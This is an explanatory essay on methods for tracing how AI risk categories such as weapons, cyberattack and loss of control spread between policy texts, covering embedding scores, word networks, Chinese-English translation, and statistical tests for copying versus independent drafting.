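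*cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)*

Here the length of a list, |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (July 2026), a Harvard team applied this measure to 91 policies. The researchers wrote descriptions of 31 topics, such as cybersecurity provisions and export controls, and grouped them under five broad goals. They split the policies into 1,854 overlapping 200-word chunks and scored every chunk against every topic. A policy's score for a topic, on a scale of 0 to 100, was that of its highest-scoring chunk.

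Most of the scores fell between 40 and 65, and it's hard to know what a score of 50 means. The scores compare policies with the team's own topic descriptions. A study of how risks spread would have to compare policies with one another, but it would have the same problem.

A toy example with three numbers shows why. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single one has such a tidy meaning, but suppose these stood for weapons, computers and regulation:

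| Clause | Weapons | Computers | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must test for help with weapons | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Developers must test for help with cyberattacks | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The products add up to 1, and each list has a length of √2, so the similarity is 1 ÷ (√2 × √2), or 0.5. The clauses name different risks, so the whole score comes from both being regulation. If regulation had a value of 2 in both lists, the similarity would rise to 0.8. A score of 50 for two AI bills could mean that about half the risks they name are the same, or only that both are AI bills.

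The Harvard team concludes that the middling scores reflect real overlap, because AI policies often pursue several goals at once. The team also acknowledges that embeddings tend to squeeze scores into a narrow range, and the data fit either explanation. The 20 policies the team chose as models of safety and security averaged 53.3 for that goal and 54.7 for national security. These policies may really serve both goals, since cybersecurity belongs to both, or the method may be unable to tell the two goals apart.

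The order of the scores looks more reliable than their size. For 73 of the 91 policies, the highest-scoring goal was the one the team had filed the policy under. This is encouraging, although the team had used the same policies to develop its topics.

Scoring a policy by its best chunk also favours long documents, as a fixed alignment score does. The policies averaged about 20 chunks each. If each irrelevant chunk had a 2 per cent chance of scoring above 60, independently of the others, a 20-chunk policy would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one such score, and a 200-chunk policy would have a 98 per cent chance. The EU's AI Act could therefore look more similar to other texts than a two-page bill does, just because it is longer.

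Embeddings also measure whether a topic is present, not what a law does about it. The Harvard team warns that the scores don't distinguish between promoting, restricting and exempting something. A bill that requires tests for biological weapons and one that exempts small developers from such tests could both score highly for the topic.

A baseline would make the scores easier to interpret. Researchers could score pairs of clauses that people had judged to name the same risk, then pairs judged to name different risks, and see how far the two sets of scores overlapped. If pairs about different risks mostly scored between 40 and 55, a score of 50 would not be evidence of a shared risk, but a score of 70 would be worth checking. Even then, embeddings would be most useful for choosing which passages a coder should read first.

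Asking a chatbot for a score doesn't easily solve the problem. The Harvard team gave the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, 50.3 for antitrust and 39.2 for industrial policy, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave it 100 and 2.5. Both methods put antitrust first, but the gap is 11.1 points in the Harvard scores and 97.5 in Gemini's, which leads to opposite conclusions about how narrow the law is.

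### Whether "safety" means the same thing everywhere

Coding and embeddings both assume that different texts can refer to the same risk. Guo disputes this, arguing that in official texts from 2023 to 2025, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise and China as infrastructure to keep stable. Guo calls this lack of a common object *structural incommensurability*.

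The evidence comes from a *semantic network*, a map of which words occur near one another. Guo slid a window 15 words wide along each text, counted the windows in which two words appeared together, and compared the count with what chance would produce. The resulting score is 0 for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts and 1 for words that always do. These are the closest neighbours of "safety", with one weaker American neighbour for comparison:

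| Texts | Word | Score | Windows with the word | Windows that also contain "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.52 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | robustness | 0.38 | 15 | 14 |
| United States | harm | 0.18 | 657 | 147 |
| China | stability | 0.24 | 135 | 128 |

For China, "safety" is *anquan* (安全), which also means security.

The American result is much weaker than it looks. A word used once in the middle of a text falls inside exactly 15 sliding windows, so the count of 15 for "robustness" could come from a single use. "Harm" appears near "safety" ten times as often, but it scores lower because the measure favours rare words and "harm" also appears in many other places. Guo's claim that Americans treat safety as an engineering property relies heavily on "robustness" and on "reliability", which also appears in only 15 windows.

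The European result has far better support because its 975 windows must come from at least 65 uses of "health". The link probably comes largely from the AI Act, which regulates many AI systems as products and often mentions health and safety together. It therefore provides good evidence about European product law but little about how the Code treats frontier models.

Coding can test the larger argument. If Guo is right about specific dangers as well as about the word "safety", careful definitions should reveal differences between the texts. They probably don't for weapons, because a nerve agent kills people in the same way in Brussels, Beijing and Sacramento, and a coder can recognise a clause about making one without knowing what "safety" means in that jurisdiction's law.

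Loss of control supports Guo's point better, because the texts can differ on who is supposed to be in control. In SB 53 it is the developer or user, while the EU Code refers to people in general. A Chinese text might mean the state. A coder who marked all three as "loss of control" would be assuming the common object that Guo says is missing. The codebook therefore needs separate columns for what goes wrong, who loses control and who has to act. If only the first column matched across countries, the description of the danger would have spread without the idea of how to govern it.

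### One Chinese text in two languages

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, one of the texts in Guo's collection, is a useful test because the government published it in both Chinese and English. It came out in October 2023, shortly before Biden's executive order. In it, the government asks organisations that develop AI to make sure it "always remains under human control". The Chinese wording, 始终处于人类控制之下, has nearly the same literal meaning, so translation causes little trouble here.

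It is harder to decide whether the sentence names a risk, because it sets a goal, keeping AI under control, and only implies the danger. A strict coder could say that the text never addresses loss of control, while a more lenient one could say that nobody would write such a sentence without having that danger in mind. Misuse raises the same problem. The initiative warns about terrorists and organised criminals using AI but doesn't name CBRN weapons, so a coder who marked that category would be adding something the text doesn't state.

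| | California SB 53 | EU Code | Chinese initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A model evades control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | AI should always remain under human control |
| Whose control | The developer's or user's | People's | People's |
| Who has to act | Developers of frontier models | Companies that sign | Organisations that develop AI |
| Force | Law | Voluntary code that supports a law | Political declaration |

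The first two rows are closer than one would expect from Guo's argument. The last two differ greatly, which fits Guo's claim that governments turn similar worries into different kinds of regulation. But one declaration for a foreign audience is weak evidence of how Chinese regulators treat the subject at home.

*Anquan* is harder to translate than "control" because it can mean either "security" or "safety". The English version of the initiative uses "security", for example where it asks for equal emphasis on development and security. The same word is translated as "Safety" in the name of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and as "Security" in the name of the Cyber Security Association of China. A search of English translations for "AI safety" would find some uses of *anquan* and miss others, depending on the translator.

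This also weakens one of Guo's conclusions. Guo finds that *anquan* links technical subjects with national ones and takes this as a sign that China merges technical safety with national security. But a word that means both "safety" and "security" would be heavily connected in any language, even if drafters always knew which meaning they intended. A fairer comparison would merge "safety" and "security" in the English texts before drawing the network. In the EU's texts, "security" is already the second-closest neighbour of "safety".

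Bilingual coders can avoid much of the problem by coding the Chinese and English versions separately and comparing the results. Where the codes differ, the translation has probably changed the meaning. Embeddings are a possible shortcut, since the Harvard team's model handles many languages, but scores comparing Chinese clauses with English ones would need their own baseline before anyone could interpret them.

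Some texts reach English readers without a visible translation step. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has co-leads from Beijing and Cambridge and uses phrases that an American coder would recognise. Its category of catastrophic and existential risks covers loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The report is better evidence that experts from several countries now share a vocabulary than that China has adopted the Western list, because the writing group states that the report doesn't represent any country's position and the contributors include European safety researchers.

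### A statute beside a company policy

Documents in the same language can be almost as hard to compare if they serve different purposes. A statute usually defines catastrophic risk to establish which risks a developer's legal duties cover, so SB 53's definition includes thresholds for deaths and monetary damage and a set of exclusions. A company's safety framework usually describes an ability that would make one of its models dangerous, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and the safeguards the company would then add. The company can require those safeguards well before anyone is hurt.

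If a coder marks both a statute and a company policy as "CBRN weapons: yes", the table omits the difference between harm and ability, the statute's penalties, the company's freedom to rewrite its policy, and any condition that ties a commitment to what rivals do. The table may still be acceptable for mapping where an idea has appeared, but it is a poor basis for saying that a legislature adopted a company's standard, because the two texts may share only the name of the risk.

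Annual reports resemble statutes even less. Saeri and colleagues counted any public statement in which a company recognised that an AI risk existed or mattered, whether or not it described a response. They list weapons and cyberattacks among the five most acknowledged risks. Under this rule, a bank that warns investors about criminals using AI to break into its systems counts the same as a developer that promises to test whether its model could help such criminals, even though the bank is describing a danger to itself and the developer is describing one its product could create for others.

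Saeri and colleagues also studied only large listed companies, chosen by stock-market value, which left out several developers of the most capable models. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the study, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. These figures seem to conflict with the safety frameworks, most of which include something close to loss of control, but they can't show how far the three-part list has spread among frontier developers.

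Some documents leave the list of risk categories to other documents. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to set thresholds for severe risks but left the details to their own frameworks. A coder who read only the commitments would leave all three categories blank, even though many signatories had already published policies naming them or did so soon afterwards. Coding the commitments together with each signatory's framework would fill in the blanks, but it would also attribute to the Seoul text a list that its negotiators never agreed on.

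## When does shared wording or a citation show influence?

Governor Hochul presented her rewrite of New York's RAISE Act as a way to align it with California's SB 53, so researchers don't have to infer that link from the wording. Most links between AI instruments come without such a statement. A researcher who has only two dates, a footnote or a run of matching words has to explain why that evidence shows that one text influenced the other.

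The argument has three premises:

- *Availability*: some version of the earlier text reached the later text's drafters before they settled their wording.
- *Use*: the drafters took something from it.
- *Difference*: without it, the later text would have read differently.

### What each trace contributes

Dates are better evidence that a source was unavailable to a drafter than that it was available. A citation is stronger evidence of availability, because a drafter who cites a report must have known of it when adding the footnote. Some citations also show that the drafter used the source, such as a note that a passage is "adapted from" another document, but one included as a formality doesn't. Long matching passages and shared mistakes are mainly evidence of use.

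None of these traces directly shows whether or how a text would have been different without the earlier one, because nobody wrote that version. New York's legislators took about 200 words from California's SB 53. If SB 53 had never existed, they would almost certainly have defined the risks in other words, so it is easy to accept that California influenced the wording. That doesn't settle whether California also influenced which risks they chose.

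New York's June 2025 text is the best available guide to what its legislators would have written on their own. Its definition of harm left out loss of control, which is decent evidence that this item on New York's list came from California's law. The evidence is weaker for cyberattack, because the June text already covered many cyberattacks as crimes.

A drafter can also copy from a text that has no effect on which risks are listed. Suppose an official is consulting SB 53, the EU Code and an industry report, all of which name CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. She copies the list from SB 53, but without it she would have copied the same risks from the Code. This happens more often as more documents include the list, so it becomes harder to credit a late adopter's choice of risks to any one predecessor, even when the wording has an obvious source.

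A claim of influence can be more likely false than true even when each of its three premises is fairly plausible. To use invented numbers, if there is a 0.9 chance that the earlier source was available, a 0.8 chance that it was used if available, and a 0.5 chance that it made a difference if used, the chance of influence is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36.

### Rival explanations

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from a question that parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? An onlooker who sees two friends jump can't tell from that alone why the second one did. The first friend's example may have inspired him, the two may have met in a club for thrill-seekers, or the bridge may be collapsing, which would make jumping safer than staying.

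Governments that name the same AI risks may have drawn on a shared source. A researcher can test for this by checking which wording each text kept from a suspected template. If two legislatures worked from the same template, the later text will often contain some template wording that the earlier one left out. If the later drafters had only the earlier text, theirs will contain none of that wording, and it may repeat changes that the earlier drafters made to the template. The test requires the template or at least a third text derived from it.

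Governments may also respond independently to the same evidence. A published experiment in which a model helped novices grow a pathogen could lead ten governments to add biological weapons to their lists of AI risks within months. If they were responding independently, their wording would probably differ, their reports would cite the experiment, and governments that had no contact with each other would act about as quickly as those in close contact.

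Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compare the public registers in which governments list the AI systems they use. They recorded which of 23 kinds of information each register asks for and measured how much the registers overlapped. If governments were copying recent examples, registers adopted within two years of each other might be more alike. The researchers shuffled the adoption dates to see how much similarity chance alone would produce, and found no significant convergence.

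Even a positive result would only have been what Das and Guha call "diffusion-consistent". Governments could ask for the same information because they face similar administrative problems, follow the same international norms, or have few other ways to describe an AI system. To identify how a design spread, Das and Guha would want evidence of relationships between adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or membership of the same professional network.

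Drafting convention is the easiest alternative explanation to check, because a researcher can search a state's older statutes on other subjects for the shared phrase. If legislators were already using the phrase in laws on terrorism or public health, its appearance in an AI bill is weak evidence that they took it from another state's AI bill. Convention can explain a standard list of weapons, but it is unlikely to explain an unusual 200-word definition that appears nowhere else in the state's laws.

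Pressure from a third party is harder to rule out. In *Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied antismoking laws and found that smaller governments seemed less able to learn from others' policies, more likely to simply imitate them, and highly vulnerable to coercion by their state government. If two small cities have matching rules, one might have copied the other, or the state might have pushed both to adopt the same rule.

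AI laws in different states may share a definition because a third party promoted it. This could be a company that wants the same definition everywhere or a campaign group that sends legislators a draft. Lobbying records and testimony can show where the third party was active. If the definition appears only in those states, outside pressure becomes a better explanation for the shared wording, although the third party may have chosen states that were already likely to act.

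Pressure from lobbyists doesn't always rule out influence by an earlier law. If a lobbyist persuades a senator in another state to copy California's SB 53, California's text still shaped the new bill. The case against California's influence would be stronger if the lobbyist had a draft that was older than SB 53 and contained the same words.

### Drafting with the same language model

Two people who have never read each other's work may now produce similar texts because they asked the same AI model for help. The best measurement of this effect comes from *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1.5 million petitions posted on Change.org between 2022 and 2024. In 2023 the site added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause.

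Users in the United States, Britain and Canada received full access to the tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. The researchers could therefore compare the change in similarity in those three countries with the change in Australia, a method called *difference-in-differences*. For example, if similarity had risen by 0.06 in the three countries and by 0.01 in Australia, the tool's estimated effect would be 0.05.

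Corpus and colleagues converted each petition to an embedding and calculated the average cosine similarity between all petitions from the same country and week. Access to the tool raised this average by 0.056 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.049 to 0.063), a 23 per cent increase from the average of 0.240 before the tool. They added this analysis after registering their main plan, but the estimate is precise, and the comparison with Australia makes it unlikely that a general change in petition writing explains the increase.

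The effect on AI-written petitions was probably larger than the average effect. The researchers estimate that the tool generated over half of the petitions written by people with access to it. If it generated exactly half, a quarter of all pairs would consist of two AI drafts. If only those pairs had become more similar, their similarity would have risen by about 0.22, four times the average increase. This calculation is rough because pairs with one AI draft may have changed too.

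The result applies only partly to legislation. Everyone who used the petition tool got the same model and the same hidden instructions, whereas legislative staff in different states may use different models, write their own instructions or use no AI at all. Lawyers and committees then revise the draft. The study also measured similarity in meaning and style, so the rise from 0.240 to about 0.30 is not evidence that an AI model would give two legislatures the same 200-word definition.

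The effect may matter more for general vocabulary and lists of risks. After the tool arrived, verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in petition titles, where "stop" and "let" had been the most frequent. Legislators in several states might ask a model which catastrophic risks an AI bill should cover and get much the same list. Their bills would then agree more because of the model than because the legislators had drawn on one another's laws.

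If the model's training data included California's SB 53, the model might also reproduce part of that law's definition for a drafter who had never read it. SB 53 would then have influenced the new bill, but the drafter could truthfully deny having copied it.

A researcher could test the shared-model explanation by asking models that were available at the time to draft the same clause several hundred times. If a distinctive phrase never appears, a shared model is a poor explanation for it. If it does appear, the researcher should repeat the test with a model trained before the suspected source became public. The phrase may come from the source if the older model doesn't produce it, but otherwise it may just be common in model output.

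### What an identical definition can show

A likelihood calculation compares how well several explanations predict the same evidence. Suppose two bills contain an identical long definition, and a researcher assigns these chances to such a match under each explanation. The numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Chance of an identical definition | Equal starting odds: before → after | Copying thought unlikely: before → after |
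|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | 0.5 | 33.3% → 54.9% | 10% → 28.4% |
| Common source | 0.4 | 33.3% → 44.0% | 30% → 68.2% |
| Independent drafting | 0.01 | 33.3% → 1.1% | 60% → 3.4% |

The chance under direct copying is only 0.5 because a legislator who copies a definition often edits it. Dividing one chance by another gives a *likelihood ratio*. The match is 50 times as likely under direct copying as under independent drafting (0.5 ÷ 0.01), but only 1.25 times as likely as under a common source (0.5 ÷ 0.4).

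To get each "after" figure, the researcher multiplies the starting probability by the chance of a match, then divides by the sum of the three products. Independent drafting becomes very unlikely even when it starts at 60 per cent. Whether copying or a common source is more likely still depends mostly on the starting probabilities.

A shared mistake could help distinguish direct copying from a common source. Suppose the later bill repeats a mistake that is in the earlier bill but not in the suspected template. If the chance of this is 0.3 under direct copying and 0.01 under a common source, the likelihood ratio is 30. In the last column of the table, the odds of copying against a common source were 5 to 12 after the definition matched. Multiplying them by 30 would give odds of 12.5 to 1 in favour of copying.

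Multiplying ratios like this works only when each piece of evidence adds something new. Someone who copies a whole definition also copies every phrase in it, so a researcher who split the definition into twenty phrases and multiplied a ratio for each would count one act of copying twenty times.

Comparing more documents also makes chance matches more likely. Fifty documents make 1,225 pairs, and if each pair had a 1 per cent chance of matching through independent drafting, about 12 pairs would match without any copying. The chance is far below 1 per cent for a 200-word definition, so this is mainly a problem with short phrases.

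### Designs that separate the explanations

Comparison phrases can show how similar two texts would be if the later one had not borrowed from the earlier one. A researcher takes these phrases from parts of the later text that probably don't come from the suspected source, such as a section on court procedure, which states normally take from their own laws. If that section matches the suspected source about as closely as the definition of risk does, similar drafting habits may explain both matches.

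*Identification of Causal Diffusion Effects Under Structural Stationarity* (Egami, 2018) formalises this check and applies it to hate crimes against refugees in Germany. Attacks clustered in neighbouring counties, but those counties also shared economic conditions and rising numbers of refugees. Egami's test uses the fact that attacks in neighbouring counties this month can't have caused a county's attacks in an earlier month. If the two are still correlated after adjusting for known differences, something else must connect them.

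Egami then subtracted this false effect from the original estimate. The correction removed a large upward bias, leaving evidence that hate crimes spread only to areas with a high proportion of school dropouts. The subtraction assumes that the unmeasured causes have a constant effect and remain equally unbalanced over time.

The same idea could work for bills. Suppose one state's 2026 bill shares 30 distinctive phrases with another state's 2025 law, but the first state's 2024 bill on the same subject already shared 12 of them. Those 12 can't have come from a later law, so a researcher should attribute at most about 18 of the 30 phrases to the law. The researcher would first have to check that the law's drafters hadn't copied the 12 phrases from the 2024 bill. The subtraction would also mislead if the two states' drafters had started working with the same adviser in 2025.

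Dated drafts give more direct evidence that a source changed a text. If a ministry's draft has no entry for loss of control on Monday, an official circulates SB 53 on Tuesday, and the entry appears on Wednesday, it is hard to explain the addition any other way. Public versions are usually much further apart in time. Between June 2025 and the amendment of the RAISE Act, New York's legislators could also have read the EU Code. The copied words show that the definition came from California, but the longer interval leaves more doubt about why the legislators wanted loss of control on the list.

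*Event-history models* are useful when many governments could adopt the same policy. The data contain a row for each government in each year until it adopts, so the method accounts for how long each government had the chance to adopt. Suppose adoption occurs in 8 of 40 rows where a neighbour had already acted, and in 5 of 100 where no neighbour had. The yearly rates are 20 and 5 per cent, and a regression can adjust for wealth, party control and other factors.

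One version studies pairs of states, with each row of data covering one possible source and one possible follower in a particular year. A researcher can then ask whether a state is more likely to adopt a provision from a state with the same governing party, or from one where the same campaign group is active. Such models need many adoptions, and because only three states have frontier AI laws, there would be very little data to analyze.

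*Network inference* uses the order in which governments act to estimate which ones watch one another, instead of assuming those connections. *Persistent Policy Pathways* (Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke, 2015) applied it to American states, using data on 187 policies. The method looks for pairs of states in which one often adopts policies shortly before the other and its adoptions accurately predict the other's.

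Such algorithms can work well. Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause (2010) report in *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* that their algorithm correctly found more than 90 per cent of connections in tests. However, if one state regularly acts before another because it has more staff, they could look like a leader and a follower even if the second pays no attention to the first.

*A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator* combines the two approaches by estimating the network and the chance of adoption in one model. Applying it to AI would require a long record of separate choices, perhaps whether each state adopted an audit duty, an incident deadline or whistleblower protection. Counting each item in a copied definition as a separate choice would make one decision look like several.

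Drafting records and interviews are the most direct evidence. An email with SB 53 attached can show that drafters had access to the bill, a marked-up copy can show that they used it, and a note about the sponsor's earlier plans can help show that the bill changed the result. Interviews can fill gaps, but sponsors may prefer to describe a provision as their own idea or as something that has already worked elsewhere. It is safer to show them the matching passage only after asking what they had been reading, and to check their answers against dated files.

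### Can observation show that policies spread?

*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) argues that governments acting alone could have produced much of what scholars accept as evidence of diffusion. In the paper's model, governments choose between policies whose benefits they don't know at first. In one version they learn only from their own experience, and in the other they also learn from one another's. The two versions produce similar patterns of adoption, so the patterns alone often can't show that governments learned from one another.

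Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, demonstrates the problem by simulating 49 states on a grid, all of which start with the worse of two policies. Clusters of neighbours with the better policy appeared even when states learned only from their own imperfect information. In a standard regression, each state's policy was significantly associated with its neighbours' policies, although no state had used information from another. Adam concludes that clusters are almost inevitable when around 80 per cent of states adopt a policy within a short time.

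A shared risk category may not show influence, because governments can identify the same danger independently. Cyberattack is an obvious danger, and if most governments add it to their lists within two years, some neighbours will do so one after another by chance. Coincidence is a much less plausible explanation for an identical 200-word definition.

Volden and colleagues also suggest looking for behaviour that the two versions of their model don't share. In Adam's simulation, the difference was in how often states reversed policy. Only 4 in 4,900 states changed policy twice when they learned alone from imperfect information. When states learned from one another under the same conditions, about 32 per cent changed twice and 31 per cent changed three times, because each nearby experiment could make them reconsider.

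The size of this difference depends on the simulation's rules, which deliberately make social learners react strongly to their neighbours. Real governments also reverse policies for other reasons, including elections and lobbying. Repeated reversals by a stable government would still be worth investigating, but frontier AI laws are too new for many reversals to have happened.

Shalizi and Thomas object that people tend to form ties with others who resemble them, which is called *homophily*. If the resemblance involves a trait that researchers haven't measured, a friend's past behaviour can predict a person's later behaviour even if neither influences the other. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone can't generally separate homophily from influence without strong assumptions.

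Suppose legislators in two states are unusually afraid of losing control of AI. Because they share that fear, they read each other's bills, and both add loss of control to their lists of AI risks. The earlier list predicts the later one, but each state would have added the item anyway. Adjusting for party and wealth wouldn't solve the problem, because these don't fully measure the legislators' fear.

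Similar governments also often face similar circumstances. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), these shared circumstances are a separate source of error, and controlling for every cause of homophily is generally impossible without extremely rich data. Egami notes studies in which such errors led the usual methods to overestimate diffusion by 300 to 700 per cent.

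If state B follows state A but A never follows B, that doesn't by itself show that A influenced B. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and found that such one-sided relationships could still appear, because the people whom others named as friends differed systematically from those who named them.

They suggest several partial remedies. Researchers could estimate how strong a relationship homophily alone might produce and check whether the observed one is stronger. They could also adjust for clusters of closely connected members, though this usually won't remove all of the bias. Or they could randomly divide the network into halves many times and test whether one half's past behaviour predicts the other's. This avoids selecting pairs by their ties, but it may have very little power to detect influence, and with a few dozen AI instruments it would probably detect nothing.

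Copied wording is stronger evidence of a connection between two legislatures than the fact that they name the same risk. A shared fear of losing control could lead both to name that risk, but it wouldn't lead them to make the same mistake in the text. However, like-minded legislatures are also more likely to accept the same campaign group's draft, which makes a common source more plausible. Their existing views also make it harder to show that the source made a difference, because a legislature that copied a definition it already agreed with may have taken the words without changing its priorities.

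Shalizi and Thomas also show that the opposite mistake is possible, where the effect of copying is attributed to people's own traits. In another simulation, people had no preference between two options and copied their friends. Because friends tended to be similar, the options soon became associated with social type. An observer who found the loss of control category mainly in the laws of one party's states might similarly conclude that the party's values explained the pattern, when those states had only copied from one another.

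### How a policy changes the debate elsewhere

Most diffusion studies count adoptions, but a risk category can spread to a state that never passes a law. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest, 2018) offers a way to study the stage before adoption. It examines how newspapers in 49 American states discussed smoking bans between 1996 and 2013. A statistical model described each of the 52,675 paragraphs collected as a mixture of twelve topics, which it identified from words that tended to appear together.

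The researchers treated each topic as a *frame*, a way of presenting an issue that emphasises one aspect. They tested whether a frame became more or less common as more states in a state's diffusion network adopted smoking bans. They took the network's connections from Desmarais and colleagues, who had inferred them from earlier policies.

| As more states in the network adopted bans | Frames |
|---|---|
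| Became less common | Bars and restaurants; regulatory details; local legislation; tobacco companies |
| Became more common | Enforcement; casinos; electoral politics; outdoor spaces |
| Changed little | Individual freedom; health |

The pattern suggests that people learned from experience elsewhere. Opponents had predicted that bans would ruin bars and restaurants, and the argument faded when this didn't happen. Concern about casinos grew as evidence accumulated that bans could hurt their business. Arguments about freedom and health stayed about as common, although the researchers had expected them to fade as people came to take them for granted.

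Gilardi and colleagues claim that earlier adoptions predict the frames, not that they cause them. They measured the link from policies to frames, so the study doesn't show whether one state's frames spread to another. Because the topics' shares of each paragraph add up to 1, a frame's share can shrink partly because others have grown.

The method would suit AI risks, since calling AI a weapons danger or a threat to human control also frames it. Researchers could compare legislative hearings before and after California passed SB 53, including hearings in states that passed nothing. If AI followed the pattern for smoking bans, claims about compliance costs would change more than basic arguments about catastrophe. This is only a guess, but one reason to expect it is that companies can report compliance costs within a year, while the absence of a catastrophe shows little about how likely one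 is.

### Influence that leaves no trace

A search for copied text would miss the influence behind the fading argument about bars. If one state's experience persuades legislators elsewhere to stop worrying about something, they leave out the passage about it.

Rewording is the simplest way for a text to lose evidence of its source. A drafter may turn SB 53's "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" into "continuing to operate after an instruction to stop". The idea might have come from SB 53, but a competent engineer might also write the new words without having read it. Only drafting records could show which happened.

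Deleted provisions can be easier to trace if earlier drafts survive. Gilardi (2016) points out that researchers can study the diffusion of policy abandonment as well as adoption. Suppose a sponsor drops an audit requirement from a bill after learning that California removed one. The earlier draft would show that the sponsor had planned the requirement, and a committee report might explain why it was dropped.

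Shared omissions are the hardest evidence to interpret, because almost every document leaves out many risks. The more common an omission is, the less it shows about influence. Suppose a drafter who copied another text's list would certainly leave out the same risk. If 90 per cent of comparable instruments leave it out anyway, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. If only 10 per cent do, the ratio is 10. These figures are invented, but most company frameworks do leave out discrimination and child sexual exploitation, so two frameworks sharing these omissions is very weak evidence that one followed the other.

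A record of how legislators responded when someone proposed adding the missing risk would be better evidence. If a witness asked them to add large-scale discrimination to a bill and the sponsor refused because California's law didn't include it, the hearing transcript would show California's influence on the list, even though the published law would not.
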